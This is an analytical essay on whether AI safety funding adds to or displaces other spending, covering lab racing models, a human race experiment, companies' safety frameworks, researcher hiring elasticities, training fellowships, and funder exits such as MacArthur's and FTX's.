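If one of three labs slows down, the other two are in a closer contest, so each month of lead is worth more to them. But each is also more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe. They respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and by speeding up if it is worth less. With four labs, the threshold rises to eight times what each lab would have without the prize. Gan's main example is exactly at the three-lab threshold,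 so the other two labs don't respond to a small slowdown.

In Gan's model, competitors do react to a drastic cut in capabilities research. When one lab reduces this research from 50% of its computing to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if a rule bound all three labs to the same cut. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing on capabilities. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is therefore more useful than any single percentage.

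In Gan's model, labs choose their speed but not their safety spending. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing on safety, the labs raise their capabilities research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. More productive safety research also makes labs race faster, which cancels 26–34% of the benefit. Faster racing would reduce what early funders achieve, but it would not appear in any safety budget.

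This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that faster safety progress favours pacing. However, their pacing firms also develop faster when safety research speeds up; the difference is that these firms wait for that research.

### Accidents that customers notice

Most accidents are much smaller. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers failures such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In the paper's model, one company supplies an AI system to several competing businesses, and each business can pay for extra safety training.

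These businesses don't react to one another's safety spending, so b is zero. Tsoy assumes that accidents are too minor for one business's improvements to change the market much. Competition still raises every business's safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profits, because having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs and so helps it win customers from competitors.

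In the model, each business pays only for the protection that its supplier's training doesn't already provide. Extra safety work by a frontier developer could therefore displace its customers' work. But the model has only one supplier, so it can't show how developers react to each other.

Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest in preventing many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophes. If so, b could be positive for safety work that customers notice and close to zero for the work early funders care about most.

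### An experiment with a simple race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

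A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing the money.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants behaved about the same whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and those who liked gambling were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so whatever they found is more likely to be due to chance.

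They found that participants tended to match their opponents. After playing Safe, a participant had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen it, which would fit a positive b. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

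The evidence that being behind made people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. In one version of the analysis, if both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out first-round choices. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

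The design also excluded the main reasons b might be negative. An Unsafe choice put only the participant's own money at risk, so nobody could free ride on an opponent's caution. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which tested frontier language models in the same race, found that the models' strategies were more extreme than people's.

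### Did safety frameworks start a race to the top?

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a type of policy that ARC Evals had helped to develop. The company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. It hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and compete to be safer, which it called a "race to the top".

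Other companies did publish similar documents, but each step has another possible explanation.

| Date | Step | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework | Britain had asked companies for safety policies before its November summit |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework | The Seoul AI summit opened four days later |
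| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to publish frameworks | Pressure from the British and South Korean governments |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish a framework and follow it | Legislators' own concerns, and the failure of SB 1047 |

OpenAI probably didn't just copy Anthropic. In October 2023, about five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI announced that it was writing a similar one, so it may well have started before Anthropic published. ARC Evals had tested models from both companies, so both could have got the idea from ARC Evals. If they did, early funders deserve some credit for both policies, and Anthropic influenced OpenAI less than it appears from the dates.

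The frameworks may have influenced rivals more through governments than through direct copying. The Seoul promises resembled the existing policies, including in their commitment not to develop or release a model whose risks a company couldn't reduce enough. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, then made publishing a framework a legal duty. This way, one company's voluntary practice can become a requirement for its competitors, including those that would never have copied it. But once a law requires frameworks, a new framework is no longer evidence that companies are copying each other.

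### Copied documents and copied spending

Suppose a company spends $2 million writing a framework and $50 million a year carrying it out. A rival that writes a similar document for the same amount but changes nothing else has matched about 4% of the company's first-year spending. SB 53 sets no minimum safety budget, so a company can comply while spending much less than a competitor.

Developers don't publish comparable safety budgets, so nobody can directly estimate b for spending. Public commitments are a poor substitute for those figures, as OpenAI's unkept promise to Superalignment and Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters showed.

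The best evidence of one developer matching another's safety spending is from 2025. In May, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against help with biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 4. In July, OpenAI did something similar for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks online. Both companies had to pay for engineers, monitoring and computing power. But their models were becoming better at biology at the same time, and each company was due to add protection under its own framework, so OpenAI might have acted in July even if Anthropic had done nothing.

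### When companies match each other's retreats

If companies match each other's caution, they should also become less cautious when a competitor does. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its promise to pause without adequate safeguards and had said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

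Similarly, in Armstrong's model, when capabilities are public and e is 1, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, and a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. In Gan's model, most of the risk remains when only one lab slows down, which suggests why a company might doubt the value of pausing alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic both made their precautions depend on their rivals' behaviour, which is better evidence of a positive b than the publication of similar documents in the same year. It also means that funders can't count on a positive b to raise safety spending. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was reacting to OpenAI, though. The two changes came ten months apart, and all the leading developers came under more commercial pressure in that time. Anthropic may also have decided that its original promise was impractical.

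### The promise to match Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Anthropic also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, regardless of what other developers did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

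This is the clearest case of one developer matching another. OpenAI responded to a specific promise within days and named the competitor it was matching. It partly followed through in November, when it gave METR and others more access.

By then, however, OpenAI had another reason to do so, because on 29 September it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Gan lists an independent outside auditor or evaluator among the accord's four layers of control. The accord is voluntary, but OpenAI had just signed it in front of the President and might have invited evaluators in without Anthropic's prompting.

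If Google, Meta and xAI give evaluators similar access, the accord probably explains much of it, but if only Anthropic and OpenAI do, the promise to match probably mattered more.

Even if companies give evaluators real access, they may not spend much more. METR has in the past refused payment from developers for its evaluations, so philanthropists have covered most of the cost. If that continues, one company's promise could lead a second to invite evaluators in, with early funders paying for both. Unless METR can hire more investigators, it may also have to move some from the first company to the second.

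## Do new AI safety jobs add researchers or move them around?

METR's shortage of investigators is an example of a problem every funder in the field faces. A foundation can pay for ten new posts within weeks, but the people who could fill them usually already have jobs, often at other safety organisations.

Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that spending on research equals the number of researchers times their average pay. If the number of researchers can't rise, extra spending only raises their pay. An employer with a new grant may not notice this limit, because the grant lets it hire more people. But if it hires them from other employers, the total number of researchers stays the same.

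### How much of the money goes into higher pay?

Most research spending pays for people, and few people can become physicists just because physics starts to pay better. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) used US survey data to study how federal research spending affected scientists' pay. From 1980 to 1984, during a military build-up, this spending rose by 11% relative to GDP. Goolsbee estimated, as Romer reports, that the rise increased physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

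Civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such pay increase, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a journalist's account of the research. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation for the result.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30–50% too high. He also argued that government spending directly crowds out private research, because it raises salaries even for firms that get no federal money. Similarly, a university lab that never applied for a foundation's grant could lose staff because the foundation's grants had raised salaries across the field.

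Later studies differ on the size of this effect. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, found that a Dutch tax scheme raised researchers' pay by about 2% when the share of pay covered by the scheme went up by 10%. But Thomson and Jensen (2013), in *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment*, measured the number of researchers in 25 wealthy countries rather than spending. They found that subsidies increased the number of researchers at least as much as earlier studies had found for spending, so higher pay had probably not distorted those earlier results much. In the defence study, Moretti and colleagues also found more research staff and only limited pay rises.

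These results weaken Goolsbee's conclusion about pay, but they don't rule out reshuffling. Moretti and colleagues suggest that an industry may find researchers easily because it can draw them from other industries or countries. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* found a similar shift between US states in response to their research tax credits from 1981 to 2004. In the long run, a 1% cut in the cost of research raised the amount done in a state by about 2.5%, but nearly all of the increase came from other states, so each state could show that its policy had worked even though the country gained very little.

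Higher pay can also be worthwhile if it buys better researchers. Thomson and Jensen (2010) raise this possibility in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, an earlier version of their study, but neither they nor anyone else had been able to measure the effect.

### How many of 100 new posts go to new people?

The answer depends on two elasticities. When pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work grows by a percentage called the supply elasticity, and other employers cut their staff by a percentage called the demand elasticity.

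Suppose 1,000 people work in AI safety for $200,000 each, and a foundation pays for 100 new posts. If the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the demand elasticity is 1, each 1% rise in pay brings in five new people and leads other employers to give up ten. The foundation therefore gets 15 people for each 1%, and pay has to rise by about 6.7% before it has 100. Of these, 33 are new to the field and 67 come from other employers. The share of new people is:

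supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity) = 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third

The field's total pay rises by about $20.4 million, from $200 million to $220.4 million. That is about $613,000 for each researcher the field gains, or three times the original salary.

Budgets would not reveal the loss of staff, because the other employers pay their remaining people more. They have 67 fewer people, but their spending falls by less than $1 million. The response rate, r, is therefore −0.67 when measured in people but about −0.04 when measured in dollars.

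The result changes a lot if more people are able and willing to enter the field:

| Supply elasticity | New to the field | Taken from other employers | Rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 33 | 67 | 6.7% |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 3.3% |
| 4 | 80 | 20 | 2.0% |

The supply of researchers is usually less elastic over one year than over five, because people need time to retrain. So the same 100 posts could mostly move existing researchers around at first and mostly add new ones later.

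The result also depends on how other employers respond to higher pay. A demand elasticity of 1 roughly describes a non-profit with a fixed budget, which has to cut its staff by about 10% if pay rises by 10%. A frontier developer with billions to spend may match any offer. If every other employer did that, and the demand elasticity fell to 0.2, 71 of the 100 posts would go to new people, but pay would have to rise by about 14% to attract them.

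Training helps by producing people who would take the job at current pay. If a training programme supplies 60 such people for the 100 posts, the foundation has to find only 40 more by raising pay. Of those 40, about 13 are new to the field and 27 come from other employers. The posts then add 73 researchers instead of 33, although some of the credit belongs to whoever paid for the training.

Nobody has estimated these elasticities for AI safety. The model assumes that pay determines who works where and that one researcher can replace another. If capable people are already waiting for jobs in the field, new posts can add researchers without any rise in pay.

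### How many people work on AI safety?

McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* has the most detailed count. He estimated that technical research had 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025. His estimates for other work, such as policy and advocacy, were 100 and 500. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

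At companies, he counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, which gave 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One commenter thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimates that several thousand people work on major AI risks, according to the wiki page *Safety Research & Resources*. That estimate includes more people at companies and universities.

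The rise from 400 to 1,100 probably overstates growth, because McAleese also found more organisations the second time. He estimated that technical staff grew by 21% a year and other staff by about 30%. Working back from the 2025 figures at those rates gives roughly 570 people in 2022. On that basis, the field almost doubled in three years rather than nearly tripling.

Philanthropic spending grew much faster, rising almost sevenfold between 2023 and 2025. Higher pay may explain some of the gap, but grants also fund computing power and work in future years.

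The field has gained people, so new posts can't all have gone to existing safety researchers. But some newcomers would have joined without help from early funders. Another commenter estimated that the number of AI capabilities researchers was growing by 30–40% a year, which gave safety organisations more people to recruit from.

### Who gets into training programmes, and where do they go?

MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. Many applicants did not meet the minimum standard, but about 600 reached the final stage, or five per place. If a quarter of the 480 finalists who did not get an offer could do useful research, they would fill another cohort.

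MATS's scoring favours people already close to the field. In the second of three selection stages, research skills made up half of an applicant's score for the empirical research track, and MATS cut that half by 40% if the applicant's experience was only distantly related to the work. Someone who scored 80 out of 100 on everything would keep the 80 with directly relevant experience but fall to 64 with distant experience. This may well select the people who can contribute soonest, but it also makes it harder for the programme to bring in people from other sciences.

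MATS says in its call for applicants to the same summer programme that 446 fellows have taken part over four years, that about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups. MATS has an interest in reporting good results. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) gave a similar figure of 78%, but only 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes, answered the survey. If none of the alumni who didn't answer worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36%.

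An outside count suggests the 80% is roughly right. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found in preliminary results that around 80% were still in AI safety. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, so adding up each programme's graduates would count some people twice.

Fellows who stay in AI safety might have joined the field without the fellowship. Suppose 80 of 100 fellows later work in AI safety, but 50 of them would have done so anyway. The programme then added at most 30 researchers. If half of those 30 took posts that equally good newcomers would otherwise have filled, it added only 15.

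Alumni's explanations suggest that MATS both adds researchers and moves them around. MATS reports that, of 123 respondents to a 2025 survey, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills increase what the field can do, while a stronger CV mostly helps employers choose between candidates, which is useful but doesn't create another researcher.

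Companies also train people, and they can pay more. Since early 2025, Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows, over 65% of whom have published work from the fellowship. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the programme's details, lists a stipend of $3,850 a week and states that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company full-time. MATS says its autumn 2026 stipend was $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Not counting those benefits, Anthropic's stipend is more than three times as large.

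Graduates of non-profit programmes join companies too. The Centre for the Governance of AI says its alumni went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025. The MATS survey doesn't reliably show how common such moves are. For one cohort of 18, it puts all 18 at frontier developers and 94% at AI safety organisations, so either the categories overlap or the data contain a mistake. The programmes' headline figures also don't show how many alumni now work on making models more capable.

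Heavy hiring by companies could also prevent new organisations from starting. *Defensive Hiring*, a study of US industries, found that fewer new firms appeared where established firms spent more on research, especially where researchers were hard to find. This is only a correlation, but a safety researcher on a company salary would have to give up more to found a non-profit.

### Whom did Britain's institute hire?

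Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) once reported over 30 technical staff and now reports more than 100. Most of the staff whose previous jobs are known are senior people, who are easier to trace, so they are a poor guide to where the rest came from.

| Previous work | Example | Immediate change in the number of safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at a company | Geoffrey Irving, who led an alignment team at DeepMind | 0 |
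| Capability research | Pawan Mudigonda, from the DeepMind team behind AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms | +1 |
| Another science | Chris Summerfield, who leads an Oxford lab on how people process information | Up to +1 |
| Intelligence services | Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's head of AI | Up to +1 |
| University study | Xander Davies, who chose AISI over a technology job after Harvard | Up to +1 |

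Irving describes his earlier jobs in *Why I joined AISI*. The AI Security Institute gives Mudigonda's and Summerfield's backgrounds. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Beaumont had worked in government since 2007. Davies's story comes from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The net effect on the field depends on what happens to the post each person left. Suppose AISI hires a safety researcher from DeepMind, DeepMind replaces her with a university researcher who already works on safety, and the university replaces him with a physicist who is new to AI safety. Three people have changed jobs, and the field has gained one researcher, the physicist. If DeepMind instead leaves her post empty, the field gains nobody. If Mudigonda's old team replaced him, AISI added a safety researcher without reducing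 capability research.

AISI probably didn't raise pay much across the field. The New York Times reports that its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. They must have wanted something else, such as public service or independence. A new employer can attract people with a different kind of job as well as with higher pay, so the simple model is less useful here. But hiring them can still leave posts empty elsewhere.

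AISI also has to keep its staff. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave because of stress and that many AI researchers were quitting, citing moral fatigue and doubts about the safety of their work. If an experienced tester leaves the field, the next hire replaces them rather than adding to the total number of researchers.

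### When is moving people useful?

Moving a researcher to a new job can do good even if the total number of researchers stays the same. Romer considers, as one defence of research grants, that a funder might choose projects better than the market does, but he doubts that governments can. The argument is stronger for safety funders, because companies have little commercial reason to do some of the most important work.

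In the earlier example, 100 new posts took 67 people from other employers. If work in a new post is worth as much as work in an old one, the field gains the equivalent of 33 researchers. If it is worth 50% more, the 100 posts are worth 150 old ones and the gain rises to 83. If it is worth 20% less, the gain falls to 13. The field loses if work in a new post is worth less than about two thirds as much as work in an old one.

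A new post might be worth more than the job a researcher leaves if it is independent of industry. TIME reported that AISI had "poached" well-known researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, and described it as a place to work on safety without the industry's conflicts of interest. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic when he joined the government, and told The New York Times that the decision was expensive.

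Leaving a company can also free people to criticise it. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI with an essay in the *New York Times* warning about its plans for advertising. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a public resignation letter that "the world is in peril". The companies may have lost useful safety work, but the public learned about disagreements it might not otherwise have heard about.

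AISI, a government institute, keeps much of its research private, and companies don't tell its researchers how they train their leading models, according to The New York Times. Irving told TIME that some experiments can probably happen only inside companies. A researcher who moves from a company to AISI may therefore gain independence but lose access, and still be unable to publish everything. Moving from a university to a company has roughly the opposite effect, with more access but less independence.

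Moves between non-profits and companies can be worthwhile in either direction, so a departure from a non-profit isn't always a loss. A researcher who joins a company might get a dangerous model fixed before its release. But if most people who can judge companies' claims end up working for those companies, outsiders will have little reason to trust the companies' research, even if it is excellent.

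### Are mentors and managers the real shortage?

Many people in the field think it has enough promising beginners and too few people to train and manage them. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, cites the argument that training programmes focus too much on producing researchers. Coefficient Giving has similarly had difficulty finding grantmakers.

MATS's numbers partly support this view. Each cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, according to MATS, while hundreds of finalists don't get a place. The mentors work at places such as Anthropic, DeepMind, AISI, METR and Redwood, which also need them for research and management. MATS now runs three programmes a year instead of two and, according to its announcement, added a track in autumn 2026 for people who want to found organisations or build the field. Its organisers evidently think the field needs more than junior researchers.

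However, the shortage of mentors may partly reflect a choice. MATS could give each mentor two or three fellows, although each fellow would get less attention. The shortage should also ease over time, since someone who entered the field in 2022 could be ready to manage others now. Some managers can also come from outside AI safety, as Beaumont did.

The shortage of experienced people still matters a great deal for a new institute. Suppose it hires 80 junior and 20 senior researchers, other employers' demand elasticity is 1 for both groups, and the supply elasticity is 4 for juniors but only 0.1 for seniors. About 64 of the juniors and two of the seniors would then be new to the field, and the institute would take the other 16 juniors and 18 seniors from other employers. More than half the people it takes would be senior, even though seniors fill only a fifth of its posts.

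Hiring senior people away from their current jobs can also reduce the number of future researchers. If a mentor trains two people a year who would not otherwise have joined the field, and her new job leaves no time for mentoring, the field loses two newcomers a year. Her new employer can avoid most of this loss by letting her continue to mentor.

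## When a funder leaves, do others fill the gap?

A new post lasts only as long as someone pays for it, so when a donor leaves, its survival depends on other funders. We can also use a departure to estimate the response rate, r. Suppose a foundation has been giving a field $10 million a year and stops. If its money had been displacing other funders' money, they should now give more. If they add $6 million a year, they have replaced 60% of the loss, and r is −0.6. If its money had been drawing other funders in, they should now give less. If they cut $3 million a year, the field loses $13 million a year in total, and r is +0.3.

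The test is easy to misread, partly because replacement takes time. A new funder has to notice the gap, hire staff and choose grants, and by then some organisations may have closed and lost their experts to other jobs. After two years there may be little sign of replacement even if donors were willing to pay.

Funders also tend to leave for reasons that others share. If a stock-market fall leads three foundations to cut back in the same year, the other two will appear to have been giving because the first was. An alarming event has the opposite effect, because it brings in new donors who seem to be filling the gap but would have come anyway.

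A funder's exit also doesn't simply undo the effects of its entry. Britain's AI Security Institute would probably keep its budget if Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, even if early grants had helped to create it. In that case, the test would miss that the grants had attracted government spending.

### MacArthur and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on international security since 1984, including arms control research, informal talks between rival countries and training for specialists. Its *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (2024) puts the foundation's nuclear grants at just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. In early 2021 the foundation told grantees that it was leaving the field. It gave them another $30 million over three years to soften the exit and made its last payments at the end of 2023.

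Estimates of MacArthur's share of nuclear security philanthropy vary. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur gave $15 million of about $47 million a year, or roughly a third. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, cited higher shares of 54% of $51.9 million in 2018 and 45% of an $81 million field. Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety philanthropy is larger than any of these.

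At first, other donors seemed likely to replace most of the money. Longview said that MacArthur's exit had prompted it to consider the field, as the displacement theory predicts. It said it could give about $10 million a year if it found enough good projects, so Toma expected a gap of only $5 million a year. Founders Pledge, whose Patient Philanthropy Fund helped pay for Toma's report, asked whether emergency money should only fill the gap or also try to correct the field's long-standing neglect.

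But Longview had been counting on money from the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 it had only about $500,000 to give to nuclear policy, or 3% of what MacArthur used to provide.

A larger response came in April 2025, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium promised up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that the members planned to raise more.

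Carnegie was already the field's largest remaining private funder, so its $4 million may not be new money. The other members' $6.2 million comes to $3.1 million a year, about 18% of what MacArthur used to give annually. Including Carnegie's contribution raises that to 30%. Both figures overstate how much of the gap was filled within two years, because the consortium made its first awards in January 2026, 25 months after MacArthur's last payments.

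The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that nearly half of the ten core organisations the foundation had supported to the end had secured at least some replacement funding. The evaluation doesn't give amounts, and some of this money might otherwise have gone to other nuclear groups. Other donors probably replaced less than a third of MacArthur's funding within two years, which would put r between 0 and −0.3.

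The effects on organisations were uneven. Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told supporters it would lose $335,000 a year. He later said the Center was stable and would adjust, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*, while the head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* called MacArthur's exit disruptive. A few grantees told MacArthur's evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. Their departure reduces the field's future capacity, and a donor who arrives in 2026 can't quickly reverse that.

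Replacement was weak even though there were plenty of organisations to fund. The consortium received nearly 500 applications and chose 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* counts more than $68 million in promising proposals, of which the consortium funded $5.4 million. Longview gave that figure while asking for donations, so it may be too high, but even a quarter of it would be about three times what the consortium awarded. Donors also had a strong reason to return after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

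### Did other nuclear funders shrink too?

MacArthur's exit can't have been the main cause of the fall in philanthropic funding for nuclear issues, though the yearly totals seem to show crowding in. Most of the fall came before MacArthur told anyone it was leaving. Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* lists totals from a database that funders use, which fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. If MacArthur gave about half of the 2018 total, other donors gave around $42 million that year and no more than $27 million in 2021. The totals are also erratic, perhaps because a grant that covers several years can count entirely in the first.

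Reasons the funders shared explain the decline better. Persbo and Seyle (2025), in *Reclaiming Relevance*, cite a former MacArthur vice president's count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 ten years later. The Cold War had ended, some funders thought arms control had stalled, and attention was moving to terrorism and civil wars. When more foundations left in the 2000s, many organisations turned to governments for money, but government funding also shrank over time. Persbo and Seyle work for PAX sapiens, which belongs to the consortium, so they have an interest in presenting it as the remedy.

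MacArthur also left for a reason that could discourage other funders. Its review had found no clear path to its main goal of ending the production and stockpiling of material for nuclear weapons. Another foundation might have concluded that the whole field was a poor investment. The Skoll Foundation, at least, said it had no plans to change its work.

The best estimate of r is therefore close to zero, perhaps slightly negative. If MacArthur had been keeping many donors away, more should have appeared once it left. There is also little sign that it attracted many. After nearly 40 years of MacArthur grants, the head of the foundation's nuclear programme said other major funders had not given the field the attention it deserved, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*.

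### The collapse of FTX

MacArthur gave its grantees almost three years to prepare, but the Future Fund's grantees had no warning. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his colleagues set up the fund in February 2022. By August its grants database listed about $32 million for AI safety, which made it the second-largest donor to the field that year. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Grantees lost money they had been promised, and some who had already been paid worried that they would have to return the money to FTX's creditors.

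Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, did not immediately fill the gap. In *Some comments on recent FTX-related events*, it announced that it would pause most of its grantmaking for the long-term future, which included AI safety, while honouring existing commitments and making some urgent grants. It then invited Future Fund grantees to apply, but warned in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* that it expected to set a higher standard than before and might refuse a sizeable fraction of the applications. It also asked to hear from other donors who could give more than $250,000.

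Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 in emergency money to support career changes by individuals who had lost Future Fund grants. This may have kept some of them in the field, but it didn't replace the research they had planned. Open Philanthropy listed its grants to affected organisations separately.

Total funding from the main donors fell the next year.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73m | $46m |
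| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $7m | $30m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m | $4m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | – |
| Total | $117m | $80m |

The three remaining funders gave $85 million in 2022 and $80 million in 2023. Taken literally, these figures mean that the funders replaced none of the lost $32 million and cut their own giving by $5 million, for an r of about +0.16.

That result depends entirely on Open Philanthropy, whose yearly totals vary widely because it often pays for several years at once. In 2021, for example, it made an $11 million grant that covered five years. The other two funders' giving rose by $22 million, which would replace about 70% of the Future Fund's $32 million. But the Future Fund had committed that money in about six months. If it would have given $60 million in a full year, $22 million would replace less than 40%.

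SFF's increase looks like a donor returning to fill a gap, although Tallinn may have planned to give more anyway. Open Philanthropy's cut looks like the opposite, but Open Philanthropy had other reasons to give less, since most of the money behind it came from Facebook and technology shares fell sharply in 2022. Cryptocurrencies fell the same year, so the two largest donors were exposed to related shocks.

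The second year is even harder to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, and by 2025 philanthropists were giving about $550 million a year to AI safety. Donors had by then replaced the Future Fund's money many times over, but ChatGPT's release was a much stronger reason to give than the fund's absence. With 2023 as the only usable year, others could have replaced anywhere from none to about 70% of the money, and the sign of r remains unknown.

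The Future Fund's collapse is also limited as evidence because the fund existed for only nine months. That is hardly long enough for other donors to withdraw in response to the fund or for a ministry to start a programme, so its end mostly tested how much spare money the remaining donors had. Longview's failed nuclear plans show that one donor's collapse can also stop others from filling a gap in a different field.

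### Can philanthropy replace federal science money?

In the third case, the government is the funder withdrawing. The US administration has been cutting federal support for science since 2025, and the amounts are far larger than any in nuclear security or AI safety. Hujber, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, reports figures from the Science Philanthropy Alliance, which encourages private giving to research. In 2023, federal agencies gave universities and non-profits $58.6 billion for research, while philanthropy supplied $24.2 billion, including $7.4 billion in income from endowments that earlier donors had built up.

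If the government cut its $58.6 billion by 10%, donors would have to give about a quarter more to make up for it. If endowments pay out 5% of their value each year, raising that to 6% would add only about $1.5 billion and leave less for later years. The Alliance concludes that philanthropy cannot replace federal funding. It has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to protect public research budgets, but the arithmetic supports it.

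Some foundations have responded. Granted AI's *Foundations Increase Payouts* reports that MacArthur has raised its spending, and that if all American foundations did so in proportion, they would give about $20 billion more a year to all causes. It puts the proposed cuts to the main science agencies at about $30.5 billion. If a sixth of that $20 billion went to science, it would replace about $3.3 billion, or 11%, of the proposed cuts.

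Even that would overstate the response. Science philanthropy was $21.5 billion in 2021 by an earlier count, so if the two counts are comparable, it was already growing by about $1.35 billion a year. Over two years, $2.7 billion of a $3.3 billion rise would have happened without the cuts, and donors would have replaced only about 2% of the lost funding. These are projections from a proposal that Congress does not have to accept. The actual two-year period runs into 2027, but donors are very unlikely to replace much more than a tenth of the cuts.

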